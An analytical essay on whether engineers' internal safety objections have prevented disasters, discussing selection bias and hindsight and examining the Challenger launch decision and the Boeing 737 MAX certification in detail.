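# Whether engineers' internal dissent has prevented failures in safety-critical industries

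## What internal dissent is, and how one can tell that it prevented a failure

Internal dissent means staff objecting on safety grounds, through any channel inside their organisation, to one of its decisions or practices. An engineer who tells a manager that a valve will stick is dissenting, and so is an inspector who refuses to sign. Some famous objections failed. Engineers argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, but managers launched it anyway. Others seem to have worked. The Onagawa nuclear plant in Japan stood above the 2011 tsunami after an engineer had pressed for it to be built on high ground.

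Whether dissent prevents failures matters most in safety-critical industries, such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals, where one bad decision can kill many people. The question is harder to answer than the famous cases make it look. When someone prevents a disaster, there is no wreckage, no death toll and none of the official inquiry that usually follows one, so the evidence may be no more than a memo.

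### Objecting, leaving and going outside

The usual vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman wrote that discontented members of an organisation can stay and complain in the hope of improving matters, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Internal dissent is voice, and resignation is exit. Hirschman noted in *Exit and voice* (2008) that one person can do both. An engineer may object for a year and then resign, or threaten to resign to get a hearing.

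Leaving can make things worse for those who stay. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman described services, among them Nigeria's railways, where the customers who cared most about quality left. Their leaving did not force any improvement, and it removed the people most likely to complain. Hirschman was not writing about safety there, but his argument implies that a resignation in protest may remove the person who understood the danger. The resignation can still help if it alarms someone with power, but a quiet departure probably weakens the next objection.

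Whistleblowing is reporting a danger or wrongdoing to someone outside the normal chain of command, often a regulator or the press. The entry *Whistleblowing* in the *Concise Encyclopedia of Business Ethics* gives roughly this meaning, but adds that some people also use the word for going over a supervisor's head. Oxford University Press's textbook chapter *Whistleblowing* also includes reports to an internal party whom the employee was not authorised to contact. Ethical Systems, in *Internal Reporting*, distinguishes internal reporting from whistleblowing and says that the great majority of employees tell someone inside first. The distinction is worth keeping because a dissenter has to persuade the people who run the organisation, while a whistleblower looks for someone who can compel or embarrass them.

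Whistleblowing often begins as internal dissent that fails. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, traced the successive reports of 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. Half made their first report to someone inside the organisation, but by the last report, more than 80% had gone to an outside party. The sample cannot show how often internal dissent fails, because an employee whose first objection worked would have had no reason to become a famous whistleblower.

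### The steps an objection must pass

For dissent to change an outcome, someone must notice a danger and state it with enough evidence for others to take it seriously, and the objection must reach whoever makes the decision. The decision-maker must then judge that the danger justifies the cost and delay of acting on it, and may overrule even a correct, well-argued objection to keep to the schedule. If that happens, someone must be willing and able to take the objection further.

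Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, attributed missed warnings to similar obstacles, namely "epistemic blind spots, risk denial, and structural impediment". These match the steps fairly well: people do not see the danger, explain it away, or cannot get the information to those who need it.

People can notice a danger and never object to it, as happened before the 1988 rail crash at Clapham Junction in London. A technician rewiring a relay room, which held the switching equipment for the signals, left an old wire uninsulated and still connected at one end. Two weeks later, work on a neighbouring relay disturbed the wire, and the next morning two passenger trains collided. According to the Hidden inquiry's report on the *Clapham Rail Crash*, a manager had visited the same relay room that June and seen loose wires hanging down. The manager thought this fell short of good practice but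 told nobody, believing "it was their way of doing things".

At Clapham, concern about cost and schedule kept the work going without anyone having to argue for it. The technician had taken one day off in thirteen weeks because the resignalling project depended on weekend overtime. A joint managing director of British Rail testified that if there were too few people for a job, "we curtail the work". But a supervisor testified that the job would have gone ahead that Sunday even if seven extra staff had not turned up. The inquiry concluded that nobody in the department wanted to be the one who cancelled weekend work. It also took the director's evidence to mean that a request to slow down would have succeeded, which would mean the staff gave up on an objection they could have won.

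Evidence also affects whether people speak up at all. In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. Employees who believed they had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if they had convincing evidence or if it was serious. This is sensible when the wrongdoing is a forged invoice, but convincing evidence of a technical hazard may not exist until the system fails.

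### Why disasters are a poor sample

Investigators who work backwards from a disaster tend to find that somebody had objected. Marcus and Nichols (1999) wrote in *On the Edge*, a study of safety at nuclear plants, that lawyers for victims "invariably find a 'smoking gun'". Such findings do not show that organisations generally ignore their engineers, because the investigators have looked only at cases that ended badly and so miss any objection that prevented a disaster.

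Social scientists call this selection on the outcome, or on the dependent variable. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) illustrates it with research on economic growth. Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing economies, typically Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and noticed that all of them kept organised labour weak. Many concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and higher repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries, which the earlier studies had left out, repressed labour just as often. Geddes claimed only that the chosen cases could not support the theory, not that the theory was false.

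The error can even reverse a conclusion. Surfing Complexity's *The perils of outcome-based analysis* (2024) points out that drunk drivers are involved in 32% of American road deaths, so sober drivers account for the other 68%. Someone who studied only fatal crashes might conclude that driving sober is more dangerous, because the data would leave out the sober drivers who got home.

Studying only disasters can make managers seem to overrule objections more often than they do. Suppose an organisation takes 1,000 risky decisions and staff object to 100 of them. Managers heed 90 of the objections and overrule 10, and one of those 10 decisions leads to the organisation's only disaster. A researcher who studies only disasters would find that managers overruled 100% of objections, when they actually overruled 10%.

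| What managers did | What followed | Cases in the invented example | What such a case can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heeded the objection | No harm | 90 | Either prevention or a false alarm; the outcome alone cannot separate them |
| Heeded the objection | Harm | 0 | The remedy was too weak, or the danger lay somewhere else |
| Overruled the objection | No harm | 9 | The objector was wrong, or the organisation was lucky |
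| Overruled the objection | Harm | 1 | The objector was right, provided the failure happened in the way he or she described; nothing about how often managers listen |

Even after the sample is corrected, we still don't know how many disasters dissent prevented. If managers heeded 90 objections, the expected number is 90 × *p*, where *p* is the chance that any given one of those decisions would have ended in disaster if managers had gone ahead. We can't count *p* from the record because it is counterfactual, and nobody observed what would have happened.

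The disaster rate among overruled objections may differ from *p*, because managers do not choose at random which objections to heed. One of the ten overruled cases ended in disaster. If *p* is also one in ten, dissent prevented nine disasters, and 81 of the heeded objections were false alarms. If managers give way mainly when doing so is easy, the heeded objections may have concerned smaller dangers, and *p* could be close to zero. If they give way when the evidence is strong, *p* could be well above one in ten. Even if the two rates were the same, ten cases are too few to estimate them precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%, which puts the number of disasters prevented between zero and forty.

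Overruling the objections did no harm nine times out of ten. A decision with a one-in-ten chance of disaster will usually turn out fine, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the objector was wrong. But a manager who had overruled four or five objections would quite possibly have seen no bad result, and would trust the next objection less.

Collecting only success stories would also select cases by their outcome. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem in their own sample, which contains only whistleblowers whose reports eventually had an effect, and they cite Geddes on it.

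### Hindsight

Even when written objections survive, knowing the outcome changes how people read them. The Hidden inquiry warned readers about "the misleading light of hindsight" before it criticised anyone by name. In classic experiments published in 1975 in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who learned how an episode had ended saw that ending as relatively inevitable. He called this "creeping determinism".

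Attempts to replicate these famous experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, succeeded in 2021 and found a mean effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is moderate to large. The other two, reported in 2024 and 2025, failed, but they may well be one project reported twice, since both also tested for a link with depressive symptoms. The size of the bias in a laboratory is therefore uncertain.

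The difficulty with old warnings exists whatever that number is. Before a failure, a warning is one of many messages a manager receives. Marcus and Nichols make this point about their own smoking guns, noting that people at work handle enormous amounts of information and struggle to sort true signals from noise. After the failure, investigators know which component broke, so they can search for every message that mentions it. They have no reason to look for warnings about components that held, so false alarms are forgotten even if no one's memory is biased.

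Judging fairly whether a manager should have overruled an objection requires knowing what information the manager had at the time, including how many similar warnings had come in and how many had proved right. Inquiries rarely have reason to count those warnings. Without that count, it is hard to tell whether the manager ignored a clear danger or took a defensible risk that turned out badly.

### What would count as prevention

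Saying that dissent prevented a failure involves two claims: that the objection changed the decision, and that the changed decision changed the outcome. The dissenter deserves less of the credit if managers were already going to delay or a regulator was about to make them. Minutes, letters and testimony can support the first claim, but the second needs more than documents.

The most direct evidence comes from a later event that tests the decision. For example, a flood reaches the height that the engineer feared, and the higher wall holds. This shows that the danger was real, which ordinary success does not. Such events are rare, and people write about the walls that a flood happened to test, so these cases show that dissent can work but not how often it does.

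A matched comparison uses two organisations or decisions that were alike except that managers heeded an objection in one and overruled it in the other. Marcus and Nichols came close to this design. They observed that most earlier researchers had studied either notorious accidents or unusually reliable organisations, and they instead followed two nuclear plants with contrasting reputations for safety over several years. The plant with the stronger reputation drifted towards danger after a large cut in its resources. This shows why matching is difficult, because if a researcher had been comparing how the two plants treated dissent, the cut could easily have produced the difference in safety. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used simulations to test rules for choosing cases and found that some were far more reliable than others for drawing causal conclusions. Random selection is not an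 easy solution when there are few cases. Collier and Mahoney (1996) accepted that selection bias was a real problem but thought random sampling might create as many difficulties as it solved.

Studying many plants can keep the peculiarities of any one from distorting the result, but major accidents are too rare to compare this way, so researchers count lesser events instead. Marcus and Nichols report a study of 74 American nuclear plants from 1980 to 1985 that counted "significant events", a regulator's category that included degraded safety equipment and unplanned releases of radioactivity. Plants whose owners had earned poor returns later had more of these events. A similar study of dissent would need a count of objections, including those that managers quietly accepted, and a reason to believe that the lesser events indicate the risk of major accidents.

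The question now comes up for companies that build artificial intelligence. Their safety commitments are published promises about testing, safeguards or the conditions under which they will stop. These promises are largely self-imposed, and a company can usually rewrite its own. Beri and Baker propose a government office to receive reports from AI whistleblowers, but they designed it to uncover breaches of regulation, and a company may be able to break a voluntary promise without breaching any regulation. Where no outside rule applies, much depends on whether staff can make their employer keep its promises from inside the company.

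## Proving the danger: the Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, a little over a minute after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the booster motors, had argued for hours against launching in the cold because they feared the joints would not seal.

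The overruled objection to launching Challenger is unusually well documented. Within months of the accident, a presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, questioned most of the people involved, and its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) quotes them at length. They all knew by then how the flight had ended, so what they said they would have done differently deserves less weight than what they did.

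### The joint and its O-rings

Each booster was a stack of steel segments full of solid propellant. The lower rim of one segment fitted into a slot around the top of the one below. Two rubber O-rings, thin loops running around the booster, sealed the gap, and a layer of putty shielded them from the flame. Each booster had three of these "field joints", so called because crews assembled them at the launch site, and every launch depended on all six joints across the two boosters.

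The designers expected the pressure at ignition to force the primary O-ring, the one nearer the propellant, into the gap and seal it, with the secondary ring as a backup. But when Thiokol filled a test casing with water under pressure in 1977, the metal walls bent apart, so the gap widened just when the ring had to fill it. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Ray repeated the objection in two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to his superiors in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not hold once the walls had moved, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, after which NASA waived its rule requiring a backup.

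After each flight, NASA recovered the boosters from the sea, and engineers checked the O-rings for erosion, where hot gas had eaten away part of a ring, and blow-by, where gas had got past a ring before it sealed and left soot on the far side. Blow-by was more alarming because a ring erodes much faster before it has sealed.

Cold mattered because it stiffens rubber. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) describe a test that Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson ran in early 1985. Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two plates, then drew the plates apart at roughly the speed at which the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes.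 Thiokol estimated that in a real booster the secondary ring was a dependable backup only for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, and that it had little chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds.

### A danger that managers had already accepted

In January 1985 a shuttle flew after an exceptionally cold spell, with its O-rings at about 53°F. When Thiokol took the boosters apart, its engineers found that gas had blown past the primary O-rings in two field joints and turned the grease behind them jet black. Thiokol told Marshall in February that low temperature made blow-by more likely, but called the condition "not desirable but... acceptable". Nobody mentioned temperature to NASA's senior managers when they reviewed the next flight later that month.

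Worse damage turned up in June, in a nozzle joint near the base of a booster that had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches of rubber, although Thiokol's model had predicted a maximum of 0.090. The secondary ring held, but gas had eroded it too. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. He wrote that a failure would result in "a catastrophe of the highest order".

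The memo had some effect. In August, Lund announced the dedicated team that Boisjoly had asked for. But its members struggled to get help from the rest of the company, and in October Robert Ebeling, a manager on the project, opened a report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling had come to think that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until someone fixed the joint. When the Rogers Commission asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

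Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, responded to the nozzle damage by imposing a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had either solved the problem or given sufficient reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The officials above Marshall who ran the shuttle programme knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, though the joint was no safer. Brian Russell, the engineer who first drafted the request, explained, "Because I was asked to do it." Allan McDonald, the manager who sent the request to NASA, argued against the launch a few weeks later for longer than almost anyone.

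All six flights landed safely. That would happen about three times in four even if each flight had a 5% chance of disaster, but the safe landings must have made the constraint look like a formality.

### The evening of 27 January

High winds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and NASA rescheduled for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F at that hour. The Thiokol engineers Ebeling gathered in Utah were alarmed, and he then telephoned McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site in Florida. McDonald asked the engineers to prepare charts and recommend a launch temperature, and insisted that this be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

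An objection from Thiokol had to pass through two levels of NASA management before it reached headquarters. Thiokol reported to Marshall's project managers, whom NASA called Level III. They reported to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston (Level II), and Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore at headquarters (Level I).

In a first teleconference at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol said it thought the launch should wait until at least noon. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, took this as advice to delay and suggested warning Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, testified that he had heard only questions that needed looking into, and he did not tell Aldrich. Reinartz confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he was the one who had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

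The second teleconference began at about 8:45. Boisjoly and others went through their charts, and Lund presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any previous flight. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice. Mulloy disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by it but would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection.

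At that point the dissenters had convinced their own managers, and Hardy's statement had given Thiokol something close to a veto, which the company then gave up.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they needed to make a management decision. Thompson walked up the table and sketched the joint for the managers again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. The decision then fell to four managers, including Lund, whom Mason told to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

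At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended a launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that managers were entitled to hear an engineer out and then decide, and that there had been no point in doing more.

In Florida, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz during the break and after the call. He also refused to sign the launch recommendation, but this did not block it because his superior, Kilminster, could sign it instead, and did so in Utah before faxing it over. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature and that one would have been unusual, since Kilminster signed all such documents.

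Shortly before midnight Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships, and they briefly discussed ice on the launch pad. Neither told Aldrich about the O-rings. Mulloy regarded the O-rings as a Level III issue that Level III had resolved.

Ice on the launch pad led to a second objection. Crews had left water trickling through the pad's pipes to keep them from freezing, and by morning icicles covered much of the tower. Engineers at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice might strike its heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, who headed Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA knew Rockwell thought it was unsafe to launch. At the 9 a.m. meeting, one of those managers, Robert Glaysher, said that Rockwell could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as a reservation. NASA's own engineers had calculated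 that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead.

The Rogers Commission called Rockwell's advice ambiguous but still thought the decision to launch was questionable. It also concluded that the ice did not cause the accident. Had the O-rings held, people would probably have forgotten Rockwell's warning, as they forget many others.

### Who had to prove what

Before earlier flights, the burden of proof was on Thiokol, which had to convince Marshall that its motors were ready. On 27 January, Lund testified, "the roles kind of switched". Thiokol's managers ended up looking for proof that the motor would fail, and, he said, "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Lund said he did not notice the reversal until days later.

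Boisjoly described the same pressure, and Rockwell's engineers faced something similar the next morning. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, recalled a NASA official asking whether serious damage to the orbiter was likely. Peller said it was probably unlikely but that he could not rule it out. He noted that NASA normally asked Rockwell to show that a launch was safe.

Not everyone on the call thought the burden of proof had shifted. Robison and colleagues quote two participants who may have been sincere: Russell, who felt the call had been very much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy, who said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours.

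The treatment of the missing data is better evidence than anyone's impression of the tone. Marshall's side asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He couldn't, and said he had been trying to get more data since October. Under the usual burden of proof, that gap would have ruled out recommending a launch, but here it counted against the objection. When Thiokol's managers came back on the line, they said the temperature data were inconclusive and recommended a launch.

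The proof Lund looked for could not have existed, as Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly. Five of the six field joints held even on the day of the disaster, so an engineer who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong.

McDonald had an argument that might have shifted the burden of proof back to those who favored launching, and it did not depend on any theory about O-rings. He understood that NASA had qualified the motor only between 40°F and 90°F, and he could not see how NASA could accept a colder launch. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F. McDonald called that reading asinine, because so large a mass of propellant would barely cool even after hours at 100 below zero. But he made the argument in Florida during the break, while Thiokol's managers in Utah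 were off the line.

### Whether the data could have shown the danger

The engineers had little temperature data that night, and it was mixed. Boisjoly compared the 53°F flight with one from October 1985, whose O-rings had been at about 75°F. Gas had blown past the primary rings on both. The soot from the colder flight was blacker and covered a much longer arc, which fitted Boisjoly's theory. Someone on the call pointed out that the damage had also happened on a warm day. Thompson's plate test supported the engineers. But four motors had fired on the ground without trouble with O-rings at roughly 47°F to 50°F, and Mulloy cited two laboratory tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F.

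NASA's full flight history was much more informative. Engineers had examined the boosters from 23 earlier flights and found damage to field-joint O-rings on seven. The table groups the flights using data from Simonoff (1999), *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*.

| Temperature | Flights with damage | Rings damaged on each of those flights | Flights without damage | Share of flights with damage |
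|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 66–70°F | 2 | 1, 1 | 8 | 20% |
| 72–81°F | 1 | 2 | 8 | 11% |

The link between cold and ring damage appears only when the 16 undamaged flights are included, because all of them took place at 66°F or warmer. Cold seems to make no difference among the seven flights with damage, which had two damaged rings at 53°F, two at 75°F and one on each flight in between. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, since the 63°F cutoff was chosen after seeing the results, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

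This is the same error of selecting on the outcome that Geddes found in research on economic growth. Here the analyst left out the successes, which held most of the information. The Rogers Commission found that managers had made this comparison using only the damaged flights. It is less clear whether anyone charted it at the time. In the introduction to *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley wrote that a plot of the damaged flights played an important part in the discussion. But Simonoff says that two Thiokol employees supplied the figures afterwards to illustrate how the argument had gone.

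The misleading pattern also depended heavily on one flight, at 75°F. Cherry wonders whether people would have read even the incomplete plot correctly if that flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. If *p* is the probability of damage to any one of the six primary rings, and *T* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the equation that Simonoff obtains from the 23 flights is:

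ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × *T*

At 31°F, the temperature at which Challenger flew, the right-hand side is 5.085 − 3.584, or about 1.50. The odds of damage are therefore *e* to the power 1.50, about 4.5 to 1, which makes *p* about 0.82. The expected number of damaged rings is about five out of six. At 60°F, *p* is about 0.14, and the expected number is less than one.

The estimated probability of damage to each O-ring at 31°F, 0.82, is very uncertain because it requires extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight. A 95% confidence interval calculated from Simonoff's results runs from about 0.16 to 0.99. Even the lower end is about one ring in six, the same rate of damage NASA had seen on each of its flights between 57°F and 63°F. Dropping the 75°F flight, an obvious outlier, raises the estimate to 0.96.

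A charred ring can still seal, so Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley then estimated the probability that a field joint would fail catastrophically. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

Lund thought he had to prove that the joint would fail. Even a perfect analysis could not have proved that, because a 13% risk of failure left about seven chances in eight that Challenger would survive. But an engineer who only had to compare two launch times could have used the same analysis to show that the launch was reckless, and would have won the argument easily, because waiting for warmer weather would have cut the risk of killing the crew by a factor of about six.

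### Four accounts of why the objection failed

The Rogers Commission mainly blamed failed communication. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The Commission also noted with some surprise that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. If this account is right, the objection would have stopped the launch if it had reached managers a level or two higher.

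Officials could easily say afterwards that they would have stopped the launch, and headquarters had not always reacted strongly to bad news about the joint. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials there on every known case of O-ring erosion, and the shuttle kept flying. But Hardy promised that night, before the launch, to respect a "no" from Thiokol. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers were almost unanimously against launching. One of them could have said so when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, but that would have meant contradicting a vice president in front of the company's most important customer, after the managers had ended the discussion.

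Better communication would not have removed the pressure on Thiokol's managers. They had heard the engineers' objections, and the Rogers Commission concluded that they reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She began by looking for misconduct and, according to an account quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, used rule violations as the test for it. She concluded that the managers had largely kept to NASA's rules, which allowed waivers. She attributed the launch decision to the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a known anomaly as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, notes that Vaughan later applied the idea to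 the foam strikes that preceded the loss of the shuttle Columbia.

At first nobody expected gas to touch the O-rings in the booster joint. When it did, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches, showed that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095, and treated the difference as a safety margin. Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that by 1985 Marshall's booster project no longer classed erosion as an anomaly, so it sent him no anomaly reports about it. The engineers had also taken part in accepting erosion. Boisjoly's main chart on 27 January came unchanged from the August briefing and included the reasons for continuing to fly. Marshall's managers had already accepted that chart as part of a case for launching.

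In Vaughan's account, a better argument on the evening before the launch would probably have failed, and engineers needed to object years earlier, when the first charred O-ring came back. That seems too pessimistic. Thiokol's engineers had not completely stopped seeing the danger, since they began the evening by unanimously recommending against launching, and the company's managers at first accepted that recommendation.

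Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Tufte counted 13 charts prepared for the decision, none of which plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. He drew that scatterplot and claimed that "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger" after seeing it. On this view, the engineers' dissent would have stopped the launch that night if they had presented their data better.

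Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart. The engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two earlier flights. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures in September 1985, along with much other information, and received none of it. Robison and colleagues also argue that Tufte's index of "O-ring damage" combined problems that the engineers kept separate, since the engineers feared gas getting past a ring that had failed to seal. Finally, they say the engineers had reason enough, as cautious engineers, to wait because NASA had never launched at temperatures anywhere near that low and did not understand why the joints were leaking. The engineers were not trying to prove that cold caused damage, according to the reply.

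Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, and part of the reply does not fit his testimony to the Rogers Commission. He testified that he had argued that night that temperature was "indeed a discriminator", which is a causal claim. But the point about the missing temperatures is strong and rebuts most of Tufte's charge. NASA could have assembled the figures, as the investigators did within months. The failure to do so dates from the autumn of 1985 and was the fault of the people who did not answer Boisjoly's request. It is also not obvious that a scatterplot would have persuaded managers who were asking for proof that the joint would fail.

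Robison and colleagues help explain why the recommendation looked weak. The engineers believed that no shuttle should fly at any temperature until someone had found and fixed the fault, but they had lost that argument in August. So they fell back on 53°F, simply because that was the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might not be able to fly until April if it agreed.

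Mulloy's complaint suggests that an objection would have had the best chance well before the launch. NASA kept a written list of conditions for launching, and Thomas testified that he would not have launched if the list had included a 53°F minimum. By August 1985 the engineers had about as much evidence as they would have in January 1986, including the blackened grease from the cold flight and the results of Thompson's plate test. But Boisjoly asked in his memo for a team to fix the joint, and the recommendations that Thiokol and Marshall took to headquarters included no minimum temperature. If NASA had adopted one that summer, anyone who wanted to launch at 31°F would have had to argue for an exception.

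## Reaching the person who decides: the Boeing 737 MAX

Thiokol's engineers made their strongest objection the evening before the launch. More than two years before the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing's engineers asked about the weaknesses that later brought down two of the airliners, so the company had plenty of time to fix them. Colleagues answered the questions, in one case wrongly, and apparently no one took them to senior managers.

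The 737 MAX began carrying passengers in May 2017, and two of the planes crashed within two years. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and software that relied on that one sensor kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

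Much of the evidence comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. They gathered about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Like other inquiries after a disaster, the investigation can't show how many similar warnings were false alarms. But the engineers wrote their emails before the crashes, so hindsight did not affect what they wrote.

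### The software and the price of simulator training

In 2011 Boeing needed to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus. It decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 because it thought it had no time to design a new aircraft. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher up. In this position, their thrust tended to push an already high nose higher still, increasing the risk of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, but FAA rules required a smooth feel.

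Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, then settled on software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Two sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. A false high reading from that one sensor would therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. On the Lion Air flight it did this more than 20 times.

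Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million on this contract alone. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House Transportation Committee that avoiding simulator training was "a design objective".

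This gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS sound minor. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. Boeing's lawyers later replied that the company had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it new. The House Transportation Committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new, but objected to how Boeing had presented it.

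### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Under delegated certification, a manufacturer's own employees check compliance on the regulator's behalf. The FAA has used some form of it for more than 50 years, because manufacturers know their products well and the agency has few engineers. About 1,500 Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, did this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the right to approve the main safety analyses covering MCAS, but delegated that too in the last few months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

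The authorised representatives could have been a good route for warnings, since they understood the design and acted for the FAA. Under an older arrangement, individual designees had dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA set up a scheme that let Boeing appoint and manage its own representatives, and that put Boeing managers and advisers between them and the FAA's specialists. One purpose was to reduce the number of inquiries the specialists received. An international team of regulators that reviewed the MAX after the crashes found that these layers prevented the "free communication of issues/concerns to the FAA".

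The rules did not require a representative to pass on a concern either. Representatives had to decide whether a design met the regulations, and if a colleague persuaded them that it did, they had nothing to report. Some also went along with decisions they might have challenged. One approved the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. In 2017 another learned that the warning designed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, and agreed to delay the repair until 2020. Boeing delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault before the first crash.

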